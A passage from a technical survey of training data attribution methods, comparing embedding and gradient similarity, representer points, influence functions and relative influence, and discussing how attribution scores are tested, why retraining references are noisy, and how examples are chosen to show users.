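| (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 19.4 | +1 | +0.68 |
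| (2, 4) | 6 | 1 | 77.4 | +1 | +3.21 |
| (5, 1.2) | 15 | 2 | −96.8 | −1 | −9.68 |

The dot product of the inputs ranks the outlier first, even though the outlier is the only opponent. Distance ranks (2, 4) first but gives the outlier the same score as (1, 2), which is a proponent. The cosine of the inputs is 1 for every point. If the outlier moved to (5, 10), on the line with the others, its influence would fall to zero, but none of these similarity scores would change.

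### Gradient dot product and gradient cosine

Comparing gradients takes the label into account again. The gradient dot product, $\nabla L(z;\theta) \cdot \nabla L(z_i;\theta)$, is TracIn with a single checkpoint and no step size. Dropping the Hessian from an influence function also leaves this dot product. In the table, it has the right sign for all three points.

Its weakness is that it grows with the length of the training instance's gradient, and instances with a high loss tend to have long gradients. An instance with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 contributes 0.9, while an almost unrelated one with length 50 and a cosine of 0.05 contributes 2.5. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, found that on CIFAR-10, gradient dot products and influence functions repeatedly selected the few training images with very long gradients, whatever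 the class of the test image.

Gradient cosine divides by both lengths:

$$\cos\left(\nabla L(z;\theta), \nabla L(z_i;\theta)\right) = \frac{\nabla L(z;\theta) \cdot \nabla L(z_i;\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L(z;\theta) \rVert\, \lVert \nabla L(z_i;\theta) \rVert}$$

Relative influence corrects influence functions in the same way. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that gradient cosine equals $\cos(r, r_i)\cos(x, x_i)$, where $r$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a one at the label and zeros elsewhere. With two classes, the first factor is +1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ, so gradient cosine is the cosine of the inputs, with its sign flipped when the labels differ.

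Dividing by the gradient norms also discards the gradients' magnitude. An instance that the network fits almost perfectly, and that barely changes the parameters, can still have the highest gradient cosine. Every instance also has a gradient cosine of 1 with itself, so the measure can't be used to find wrong labels by self-influence.

Examples can also have similar gradients without having similar subject matter. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and structured data. Different benchmarks in the same kind of format had gradient cosines of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while the same benchmark in two different kinds of format had a cosine of about 0. This is evidence against treating gradient cosine as a sign of shared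 skills. It may still be a rough guide to influence, since those examples may well teach the model an answer format.

### Representer points

In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) showed how to write a prediction exactly as a sum over training instances. Most classifiers end in a linear layer that multiplies the embedding $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get one raw score per class, $s = Wh$. Suppose training minimises the average loss plus a penalty $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$ on the size of these weights.

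1. When training has converged, the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial W} + 2\lambda W = 0$.
2. Because the layer is linear, each instance's gradient is a product of two vectors, $\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_i} h_i^\top$.
3. Solving for the weights gives $W = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i^\top$, where

$$\alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_i}$$

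4. Multiplying by the embedding of the explained instance gives

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,(h_i \cdot h)$$

Each term in the sum, called a representer value, is the similarity of two embeddings multiplied by a weight $\alpha_i$ that depends on how badly the model fits the training instance. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $\alpha_i$ is positive for the instance's own class and negative for the others, so a similar image with a different label lowers the score. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, show that many other methods also combine a training instance's overall importance with its similarity to the explained instance. They prove that only scores of this form satisfy a particular set of axioms.

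With $\lambda = 1/3$, the slope in the three-point example becomes 0.5 and the prediction at $x = 3$ is 1.5. The representer values are 2.25 for (1, 2), 9.00 for (2, 4) and −9.75 for the outlier, which sum to 1.5. But deleting the outlier and refitting with the same relative penalty raises the prediction by only 2.79 rather than 9.75, because the weights of the other two points also change. The representer values also depend heavily on the penalty. Reducing the penalty to a tenth changes the outlier's value to −108.7 but the prediction only to 1.59.

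Yeh and colleagues used the method on a network that classifies photographs of animals and had labelled 12 of 181 antelopes as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most lowered the antelope score. Each of the four showed antelopes with another animal, such as an elephant or a zebra, and carried the other animal's label. The researchers inferred that the network had learned to lower the antelope score when small antelopes appear beside something large. This inference is useful, but confirming it would require retraining the network without the four images.

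On CIFAR-10, the method took 0.1 seconds per test image after 7 seconds of preparation, while influence functions took 267 seconds per image. The preparation is needed because the decomposition holds only if the last layer has the penalty and has converged very precisely, and few networks meet both conditions. Yeh and colleagues therefore retrain the last layer of an existing network, with the penalty added, to imitate the original outputs. The two sets of outputs had a correlation of almost 1 on CIFAR-10, but the method still explains the retrained network rather than the original. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) suggests that one could count the method as intrinsic, meaning built into the model, because it depends on this set-up.

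It also uses only the last layer. Hammoudeh and Lowd report attacks on training data that show up only in a network's first layer. Yeh and other colleagues later argued in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) for comparing gradients in the word-embedding layer of language models instead. Vitel and Chhabra disagree in *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025). They added noise to language datasets, removed the 30% of training instances with the lowest scores and retrained, and found that the middle attention layers gave better scores than the first or the last.

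### The comparison on BERT

Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues made the best-known case for simple similarity in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021). They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, on two tasks. The first, SST-2, is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and has 6,920 training sentences. The second, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and they used a sample of 10,000 pairs.

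They first compared how the methods ranked 500 training instances for 100 test instances. Gradient dot products ranked them much as influence functions did, and gradient cosine ranked them much as relative influence did, so the Hessian made little difference. Influence functions over BERT's top five layers also agreed closely with a version that used only the last layer. Embedding similarity correlated only modestly with any of the gradient methods.

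Then, for each of 50 test instances, they removed the 50 or 500 training instances that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and recorded the change in the probability of the original prediction. The gradient methods used only the last layer in this test. The table shows the average changes, and its last column shows the result of a separate test on word overlap.

| Method | SST-2, top 50 | SST-2, top 500 | MNLI, top 50 | MNLI, top 500 | Word overlap |
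|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 | 0.40 |
| Embedding distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 | 0.56 |
| Embedding cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 | 0.56 |
| Embedding dot product | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.106 | −0.273 | 0.44 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 | 0.43 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 | 0.55 |
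| Influence functions | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 | 0.43 |
| Representer points | −0.114 | −0.490 | −0.002 | −0.230 | 0.43 |

Pezeshkpour and colleagues judged all the methods effective compared with random removal. That is clearly right when 500 instances are removed but doubtful for 50, since random removal itself varied by about 0.02, and on MNLI none of the four methods in the lower half of the table did noticeably better than random removal. The result for 500 is causal evidence that groups of similar instances matter to a prediction. But 500 instances are 5% to 7% of the training data, so it is weak evidence about whether the first instance in the list matters more than the four-hundredth.

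The word-overlap test used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that assume one sentence follows from another because the two share words. For test pairs on which BERT made this mistake, a good method should find training pairs that also share many words. Embedding distance, embedding cosine and gradient cosine did so, but the scores that long vectors can dominate did little better than random choice. So how a method handled vector length mattered more than whether it compared embeddings or gradients. Training pairs selected using embeddings from a separate model, sentence-BERT, had no more overlap than randomly chosen pairs.

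Speed was the strongest argument for embedding similarity. On a 2015 graphics card, influence functions over five layers took about 5 minutes per test instance, the last-layer version took under 0.01 seconds, and embedding similarity took under 0.0001 seconds. At those rates, processing all 1,821 SST-2 test sentences would take about six days with the five-layer version and under 0.2 seconds with embedding similarity.

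### Tests that reward likeness

Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 measures on image, text and tabular data. They checked whether rankings changed when they replaced the trained network with an untrained one, and whether the top-ranked training instance had the class that the model predicted. They also ran a harder version of the second test, in which they merged the original classes into two and checked whether the top-ranked instance came from the same original class as the test instance.

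| Measure | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Embedding cosine | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Embedding distance | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Embedding dot product | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence functions | 0.372 | 0.309 |

They recommend gradient cosine. It scored almost perfectly on the first test, which is unsurprising because the measure includes the label. The second test is more informative, because comparing the label factor alone did no better than chance on it.

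Both tests measure whether an explanation looks sensible to a user, but an influential instance may not look sensible. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, object that an instance of another class can teach a model what to exclude, and that an instance near the decision boundary can affect a prediction more than an exact copy of the input does. They prefer tests in which the cause of a prediction is known, so they added a small mark to some training images and changed the labels. They then checked which methods gave these images high scores when the mark made the network misclassify a test image. With scores averaged over 20 networks, every method they tried succeeded on handwritten digits. On handwritten letters, only TracIn and gradient cosine succeeded, while representer points and gradient dot products failed.

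Embedding similarity has looked even better on larger language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, then looked for the training examples behind its harmful answers. The training example with the most similar embedding was harmful 97.7% of the time. For three gradient-based methods, the figure was between 0.1% and 7.3%.

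Here the harmful examples, at least as a group, did cause the model to comply with harmful requests. It complied 90% of the time after training on the mixture, but less than 1% of the time after training on harmless examples alone. This evidence comes from the separate training runs, though, and the similarity scores do not show which of the 20 examples mattered. In the study's other tests, Li and colleagues assumed that the most influential examples were those of the same category or with the same planted trigger, which favours any method that looks for similarity.

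### When similarity is enough

Embedding similarity is sufficient evidence that the model represents two instances alike. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that this holds by construction if the embeddings come from the same encoder that feeds the prediction. This is enough to find near-copies. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues used training instances as their own test instances, embedding distance and cosine similarity ranked the identical training instance first every time, whereas gradient dot products and influence functions almost never did. Embedding similarity is also a sensible way to find the rest of a harmful batch once a problem has been traced to a few of its members, or to pick a group of instances to delete in a retraining experiment.

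Embedding similarity is a poor way to shortlist training examples for a gradient method. Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two training documents a second method would rank higher. Between embedding and gradient methods, the accuracy was no higher than 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. They advise filtering with a method from the same family that needs less compute, such as plain gradient similarity before influence functions.

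Suppose the five training images closest to the misclassified photograph of a microphone all show microphones of the same style. A user can conclude that the network treats these images as similar to the photograph. Their labels and what the network learned from them determine whether they pushed the prediction towards "band-aid" or away from it.

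## Testing whether influence scores are correct

Training images that resemble the photograph whose prediction is being explained look like a convincing explanation, whether or not they affected the prediction. The true causes are unknown, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of test. Some require retraining models on parts of the data, typically hundreds or thousands of times. Others use a practical task, such as finding wrong labels, which takes less compute but only partly measures a method's quality.

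### What each test assumes

The most literal test deletes training instances one at a time, retrains the model after each deletion, and correlates the measured changes in the prediction with the influence scores. It assumes that retraining can measure the effect of a single deletion. If it can, agreement is direct evidence that the prediction would have changed without a given instance. However, a few large effects can produce a high correlation even if the method ranks all the other instances badly. The test also ignores the effect of deleting several instances together, so a method can pass while giving two near-duplicates scores near zero, even if deleting both would change the prediction.

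Removal tests delete the top-ranked instances together and compare the result with random deletions. A variant, the brittleness test, counts how many removals it takes to flip a prediction. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran a large removal test with their open-source attribution library. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on 130 million tokens, mostly text from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on that test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. The chosen tokens clearly mattered as a group, but a method can pass this test even if it ranks those tokens in the wrong order. A simple search for biological terms might also have beaten random removal.

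The linear datamodeling score compares summed influence scores with the outputs of models trained on random subsets, so it tests all the scores at once, including those of opponents. A high value shows that the scores predict the effects of many different changes to the data. However, a crude method that gives every image of the right class the same positive score could still beat chance, because random subsets differ slightly in how many images of each class they contain.

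This test also assumes that effects add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a counterexample with four groups of training data, in which the model succeeds only if it is trained on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the scores of any two groups sum to 1/2. These scores are correct Shapley values, but they cannot rank groups 1 and 3, which are enough for the model to succeed, above groups 1 and 2, which are not.

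Some tests plant a known cause in the training data, by changing some labels or by adding a small mark to some images and relabeling them, and then check whether the method finds the altered instances. Success shows that the method can detect a strong, known cause. But gradient length alone finds many wrong labels, and a method that only measures similarity may find the marked images because they share the mark. These tests also only require a method to separate altered instances from unaltered ones, and Tong and colleagues found that TRAK can separate two groups without ranking the instances exactly.

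A fifth test is to recompute the scores on an untrained network. The assumption is that an explanation of a trained model should depend on what the model learned, so scores that hardly change are suspect. Changed scores show only that the method uses the parameters, because a method that used the parameters only to generate random numbers would also pass.

Influence scores computed before training can still beat chance on the other tests. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* computed TRAK scores on randomly initialised networks, including an image network for telling cats from dogs. The linear datamodeling scores were above zero, and TRAK also found flipped labels better than chance. For GPT-2, scores computed before fine-tuning did slightly better than scores computed afterwards, at 0.182 against 0.161. A result above zero is therefore weak evidence that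 a method's scores are correct. Reporting how much the method gains over its own scores on the untrained model would be more informative.

### Why the reference value is noisy

Suppose the loss on the explained instance has a standard deviation of 0.1 across random seeds, and deleting one training instance raises the average loss by 0.001. Estimating that increase with a standard error of 0.0005 would take about 80,000 training runs with the training instance and another 80,000 without it.

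The noise is large even when far more of the data changes. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained thousands of models on random halves of three datasets, using many seeds for each half. They compared the variance in a model's output due to the seed with the variance due to the choice of subset. Call the ratio $\lambda$. If one averages the outputs of $R$ models per subset, the seed noise does not change their covariance with the attribution scores, but it does increase their variance. The observed correlation is therefore

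$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

The last three columns of the table use this formula to give the highest correlation that a perfect method could expect.

| Dataset and model | Models trained | λ | 1 run per subset | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 12,000 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI, BERT | 8,000 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | >0.99 |
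| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, the seed caused more than three times as much variance as the choice of which 25,000 images to train on. Deleting a single image has a much smaller effect than that choice. The two language models started from pretrained parameters, which probably explains their lower noise.

Vary and colleagues also show how to correct for the noise. Two runs per subset are enough to estimate the seed variance, which one can then subtract. Under their error bounds, halving the error takes about four times as many runs with this correction, compared with eight times as many when only averaging over seeds. They also remove a bias that arises with few subsets. With this second correction, 32 subsets gave TRAK's score on CIFAR-10 as accurately as 96 had without it.

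### Instability across seeds and data order

K and Søgaard measured how much attribution scores change between training runs. They trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones, and others on about 800 handwritten letters. For each of 200 test images, they scored every training image, then retrained the networks with a different random initialisation or data order and scored the images again. The table gives the average correlations between the two sets of scores for the digits. The second-to-last column compares scores from two separately trained networks, and the last column compares scores averaged over two separate sets of 20 networks.

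| Method | New initialisation | New data order | Two networks | Two averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.043 | 0.112 | 0.238 | 0.595 |
| Influence functions | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.782 | 0.849 | 0.811 | 0.939 |
| Representer points | 0.862 | 0.972 | 0.896 | 0.995 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.782 | 0.933 | 0.759 | 0.960 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.955 | 0.976 | 0.929 | 0.996 |

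Leave-one-out retraining used the same seed before and after each deletion, but its scores under one initialisation still barely predicted its scores under another. Small changes to the damping altered the influence-function scores a great deal, so those results may partly reflect the choice of damping.

Even where the correlations in the lower rows are high, the top-ranked training images can change considerably. On the letters, gradient cosine had a correlation of 0.963 between initialisations, but only 35% of the top tenth of training images stayed the same. This overlap matters more than the overall correlation because an explanation usually shows only the top few images. A stable method can also be inaccurate. Representer points were among the most stable methods but failed to find the poisoned letters.

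K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining cannot be a gold standard, because an instance's influence depends on the state of the model and on the other training data. They propose judging methods by whether they detect poisoning, as in their test with marked and relabelled images. This largely avoids the noise problem because the planted effect is strong. In the digit test, 100 training images carried the mark. But because the effect is strong, detecting it is weak evidence that a method can measure the small effects typical of clean data.

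Their simple improvement is to average each score over networks trained with different initialisations and data orders, much as TRAK does with several models. Averaging made most methods much more stable, but it only partly helped leave-one-out retraining, whose rank correlation rose from 0.05 to just 0.13 on the digits and showed no real improvement on the letters. Twenty networks may be too few to detect such small effects.

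The instability also appears in language models trained by online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tried to trace a learned behaviour to particular attempts in three runs that differed only in the seed. A score based on the gradient's direction beat chance in the second and third runs, and one based on its length beat chance in the first and third, so a researcher with only one run could have concluded that either method was better.

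### Influence on a distribution of models

If training is random, an instance influences a whole distribution of possible models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define influence as the difference between the distributions of a model's output with and without the instance. They give three ways to measure it:

- **Mean influence** is the change in the average output.
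- **Variance influence** is the change in how much the output varies between training runs.
- **Wasserstein influence** is the distance between the two distributions, based on how far one would have to move the values in one to turn it into the other.

The training points that most affect the average prediction can differ from those that most affect how much retrained networks agree. In a small regression task, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the retrained networks disagree widely. Most attribution methods would overlook the second point.

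To estimate these quantities without retraining for every deletion, one can train several models on all the data, use influence functions or unrolling to estimate how deleting an instance would shift each model's output, and compare the shifted outputs with the originals. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find MNIST images whose removal would make an output vary less between training runs but hardly change its average. When they retrained without those images, the output changed as predicted.

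They dispute the view that leave-one-out retraining is broken as a reference and call it "just noisy". A single deletion changes the distribution so little that detecting the change takes many samples. In their experiments, common methods approximated the distribution after a deletion well. That alone is weak evidence, because predicting no change would also be nearly right. The experiments of K and Søgaard don't settle this dispute, because their results for the digits suggest a weak average effect, while those for the letters could be noise around almost any small effect or none.

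The distributional view also provides a new justification for influence functions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, as training continues with suitably shrinking steps, unrolling estimates converge to influence function estimates, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof assumes that training settles in a local minimum, along with several technical conditions, but it doesn't require the loss to be convex. In a small network predicting concrete strength, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 0.9 late in training.

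### One model or a training procedure

The linear datamodeling score usually averages over random seeds, so it tests how well a method predicts mean influence. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* argues that such a score cannot evaluate attribution for one particular trained model, which is usually what a user wants explained. TracIn, for example, gives this kind of attribution because it follows a single training run.

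Ilyas and Engstrom state the problem precisely. Let $f(S)$ be the output of a model trained on the subset $S$ with a random seed, and let $\hat{f}(S)$ be a method's prediction of that output. The expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{f}(S) - f(S))^2\right] = \left(\hat{f}(S) - \mathbb{E}[f(S)]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f(S)]$$

A better method can reduce the first part. The second part comes from the random seed, so no method that uses only the data can remove it.

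Fixing the seed, the initial parameters and the order of the data removes the variation between training runs. A method that predicts the outcome perfectly for every seed also gives the average outcome, but a method that is right about the average may be wrong about every individual model. With the seed fixed, however, the scores depend on details that a user would probably consider accidental. For example, MAGIC's rankings for small language models changed almost completely with the seed. Fixing the seed also requires access to the original training set-up, which people who download a finished model rarely have.

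Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, offer a different reply for people who have the training data but only the final model. Such a person can't go back and measure what an instance contributed, but can measure how sensitive the model is to it now. The procedure is to continue training the model without the instance, continue training another copy on all the data, and take the difference in their losses:

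$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[L\left(z;\, \theta'_{-i,\xi}\right) - L\left(z;\, \theta'_{\xi}\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta'_{-i,\xi}$ are the parameters after further training on all the data except instance $i$, $\theta'_{\xi}$ are the parameters after further training on all the data, and $\xi$ is the random order of the data. Subtracting the second loss removes the effect of further training itself.

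Like the proximal Bregman response function, this reference starts from the trained parameters, so agreement with it does not show that an instance caused the original mistake. Wei and colleagues tested eight gradient-based methods against it on tabular, image and text data. First-order methods, such as the gradient dot product, sometimes matched it well at first but became less accurate as further training continued. Influence functions were more consistent but never as accurate as the first-order methods at their best.

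One can also accept the objection and limit the claim. Averages over seeds are appropriate for someone choosing photographs for the next training set, who needs to know about the training procedure. For the microphone error, such an average can only show that networks trained on these photographs tend to make the mistake because of certain images.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on the same task. They fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and attributed the loss on 50 test passages. They then retrained the model 400 times to compute the linear datamodeling scores.

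| Method | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run, differentiated exactly | 0.983 ± 0.005 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run, with approximate curvature for each | 0.387 ± 0.039 |
| EK-FAC | The final model, with approximate curvature | 0.257 ± 0.015 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with approximate curvature and compressed gradients | 0.184 ± 0.015 |

Methods that use more of the training run rank higher, and Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method closest to exact differentiation that one's budget allows. TrackStar and EK-FAC are more practical than MAGIC for explaining many predictions because they can store and reuse the training gradients. Model size also limits which methods can be run. On one machine with eight A100 graphics processors, the library could run plain gradient dot products for a model with 72 billion parameters, but EK-FAC only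 for one with 14 billion.

MAGIC leads partly because the comparison follows Ilyas and Engstrom in holding the seed fixed, which is the setting MAGIC is designed to predict. This puts methods that estimate average behaviour at a disadvantage. A single MAGIC calculation should not be expected to score 0.98 if the retrained models used new seeds.

Scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable even when the method, model and dataset have the same names. Vary and colleagues also tested EK-FAC on GPT-2 and WikiText, and got a score of 0.464 instead of 0.257. They averaged the attribution scores over ten models and the outputs over five seeds, and they trained with a different batch size. Any of these choices could account for part of the gap, so the difference doesn't show that their version of EK-FAC is more accurate.

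They also found that they could forecast the benefit of larger ensembles from small ones. With two models, or five for the noisiest version of TRAK, their forecasts on CIFAR-10 and QNLI were within 0.008 of the scores they later measured. This reduces the computation needed to compare methods, but the comparison still requires retraining the model on many subsets.

Even retraining on subsets is impractical for the largest language models. The library from Quirke and colleagues includes a test that avoids retraining by using invented facts. It checks whether a method retrieves the training texts that logically entail a given fact. The test assumes that the model learned each fact from the texts that support it. A search engine that matched texts by meaning could also pass without using the model.

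## Choosing which examples to show and how people use them

Scoring every training instance for one ImageNet prediction produces 1.28 million numbers, but a person can look at perhaps ten images. The ten highest-scoring instances often make a poor explanation, even when the scores are accurate, because they tend to be the same few odd instances for every prediction and often resemble one another. The scores also decrease gradually, so there is no clear cutoff between the influential instances and the rest.

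### Outliers that influence everything

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) used influence functions to find the five strongest proponents for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. The 50,000 results included only 4,869 different training images. The network fitted many of these images poorly, assigning their labels an average probability of 0.51.

Training instances with a high loss tend to have large gradients, so changing the weight of one affects the predictions for many inputs. These globally influential instances are often mislabelled or unusual. A developer cleaning a dataset wants to see them, but a user who is shown the same mislabelled frog image to explain both a ship prediction and a cat prediction learns little about either.

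Barshan and colleagues propose a remedy called relative influence, which compares training instances after limiting how much each may change the model. Here $g_i$ is the gradient of training instance $z_i$, $g$ is the gradient of the explained instance, and $\epsilon$ is the change in the weight of $z_i$.

1. Allow the parameters to move by a distance of at most $\delta$.
2. By the influence-function approximation, they move by $-\epsilon H^{-1}g_i$, so the size of $\epsilon$ can be at most $\delta / \lVert H^{-1}g_i \rVert$.
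3. The loss on the explained instance changes by $-\epsilon\, g^\top H^{-1} g_i$. Insert the largest $\epsilon$ that step 2 allows.
4. Drop $\delta$, which is the same for every instance. The score that remains is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{rel}}(z_i, z) = \frac{g^\top H^{-1} g_i}{\lVert H^{-1} g_i \rVert}$$

A second version limits the change in the model's predictions instead of its parameters. It divides the influence by the square root of the instance's self-influence:

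$$\frac{\hat{\mathcal{I}}(z_i, z)}{\sqrt{\hat{\mathcal{I}}(z_i, z_i)}}$$

Mislabelled instances tend to have high self-influence, so this pushes them down the ranking. Like gradient cosine, both versions compare directions and ignore the size of an instance's effect. In the three-point example, the first version gives 13.2 for both proponents and −13.2 for the outlier. A model with one parameter can move in only two directions, so relative influence can separate proponents from opponents but can't rank the instances within each group.

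With relative influence, about 26,400 different images filled the 50,000 places on CIFAR-10, with an average probability above 0.9. Barshan and colleagues also checked the effect on a logistic regression trained on handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, they removed the strongest proponent and retrained the model with the same seed.

| How they chose the removed instance | Change in loss on the test digit | Change in parameters | Change in loss across the training set |
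|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| Relative influence, first version | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Relative influence, second version | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

Relative influence kept about four-fifths of the effect on the chosen digit and reduced the side effects to about a tenth. The standard errors in the first column are 0.002 to 0.003, so the advantage over the nearest neighbour is less certain than the reduction in side effects.

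The examples chosen by relative influence also look more sensible. A small text network classified the surname Vasyukov as Russian. The strongest proponents according to influence functions were Russian names that the network mistook for Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Jugai. The strongest according to relative influence were names like Gasyukov and Haryukov.

### Repetition

Examples chosen by relative influence can still resemble one another. In *DIVINE*, Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict whether law students pass their first year, then looked for the training instances that most widened the gap in accuracy between men and women. Seven of the top eight were men who had passed, mostly with poor admission-test scores. When Bhatt and colleagues rewarded variety as well as influence, five of the eight were women with high grades who had failed, a pattern that someone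 reading only the ranking by influence alone would have missed.

Their method selects a set $S$ of $m$ instances that maximises

$$\sum_{i \in S} \mathcal{I}_i - \gamma \sum_{i,j \in S} \phi(i,j)$$

where $\mathcal{I}_i$ is the influence of instance $i$ on whatever is being explained, $\phi(i,j)$ is the similarity of two instances, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for similarity. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the algorithm is greedy. It adds one instance at a time, each time the one that most improves the total.

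The user has to choose $\gamma$. Bhatt and colleagues suggest either giving up a fixed share of the influence, such as 10%, or choosing the value that spreads the selected instances furthest apart. On Fashion-MNIST, giving up about 10% of the influence increased diversity by 50%. But the method doesn't filter out outliers, so if outliers have the highest scores, it returns a varied set of outliers.

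### Cut-offs and opposing examples

*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) combines a cut-off with a choice of examples that depends on what the user wants to know. The middle half of the scores lie between the quartiles $Q_1$ and $Q_3$, and an instance counts as influential if its score is above $Q_3 + 3(Q_3 - Q_1)$ or below $Q_1 - 3(Q_3 - Q_1)$. If the quartiles are −0.01 and 0.01, the limits are −0.07 and 0.07. In a bell-shaped distribution, fewer than one score in 400,000 would pass, so the rule keeps only scores that are extreme compared with the others. The multiplier of 3 came from trial and error, and a different one would give a different set of influential instances. Molnar instead summarised all the scores with a decision tree, which avoids a cut-off.

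AIDE then sorts the remaining instances into four groups by the sign of their influence and by their label. The table shows these groups for the microphone photograph, using the network's answer, "band-aid", as the label of the explained instance. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Group | Influence | Label | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Positive | Band-aid | Band-aids shaped like the microphone |
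| Support by contrast | Positive | Microphone | Microphones of a different style |
| Oppose | Negative | Microphone | Microphones of the same style |
| Oppose by contrast | Negative | Band-aid | Band-aids that look nothing like the microphone |

For a correct prediction, AIDE shows the two supporting groups. For an ambiguous one, it shows "support" and "oppose", and for a wrong one all four. Within each group, it greedily picks the set $S$ with the highest value of

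$$\sum_{i \in S}\left(\alpha\,|\mathcal{I}(z_i,z)| + \beta\,P(z_i,z)\right) + \gamma\,D(S)$$

where $P$ is the similarity of a training instance's embedding to that of the explained instance and $D$ is the diversity of the set. The weights were 0.2 for influence, 0.8 for similarity and 0.5 for diversity.

Nematov and colleagues also prove a result that explains why opponents are useful. Suppose there are two classes and the usual logistic loss, and the model gives label $y$ a probability of $p$. Write $\bar{y}$ for the other label. Then

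$$\mathcal{I}(z_i, (x, y)) = -\frac{1-p}{p}\,\mathcal{I}(z_i, (x, \bar{y}))$$

Changing the label on the explained instance therefore reverses the ranking. The strongest opponents of one label are the strongest proponents of the other, so a user who sees both ends of the ranking sees the main evidence for each.

In one example from Nematov and colleagues, a network trained on photographs of dogs and fish had labelled a fish "dog". People appeared in all the images in the "support" and "oppose" groups, but were not a distinguishing feature of the fish photographs in "support by contrast". The researchers inferred that the network associated people with dogs. They also found other misclassified fish photographs with people in them, which fits the inference, but they did not retrain the network on different photographs to confirm it.

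Unlike Barshan and colleagues, they think users sometimes need to see outliers. To test this, they planted labelling rules in a collection of text messages, such as that all French messages are spam, and broke each rule in a minority of cases. A good explanation of a French message should include French messages labelled as spam among its proponents and the exceptions among its opponents. The table gives the share of the examples shown that fit this description.

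| Method | French: follow the rule | French: break it | Short questions: follow the rule | Short questions: break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Influence functions | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Relative influence | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Relative influence did badly because it marks down instances with a large overall effect, and the exceptions have a high loss. This is good evidence that removing outliers can hide the reason for a prediction. It is weaker evidence for AIDE, because AIDE puts most of its weight on similarity, French messages resemble each other, and Nematov and colleagues did not compare AIDE with a plain search for similar messages.

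### Scoring a whole selection

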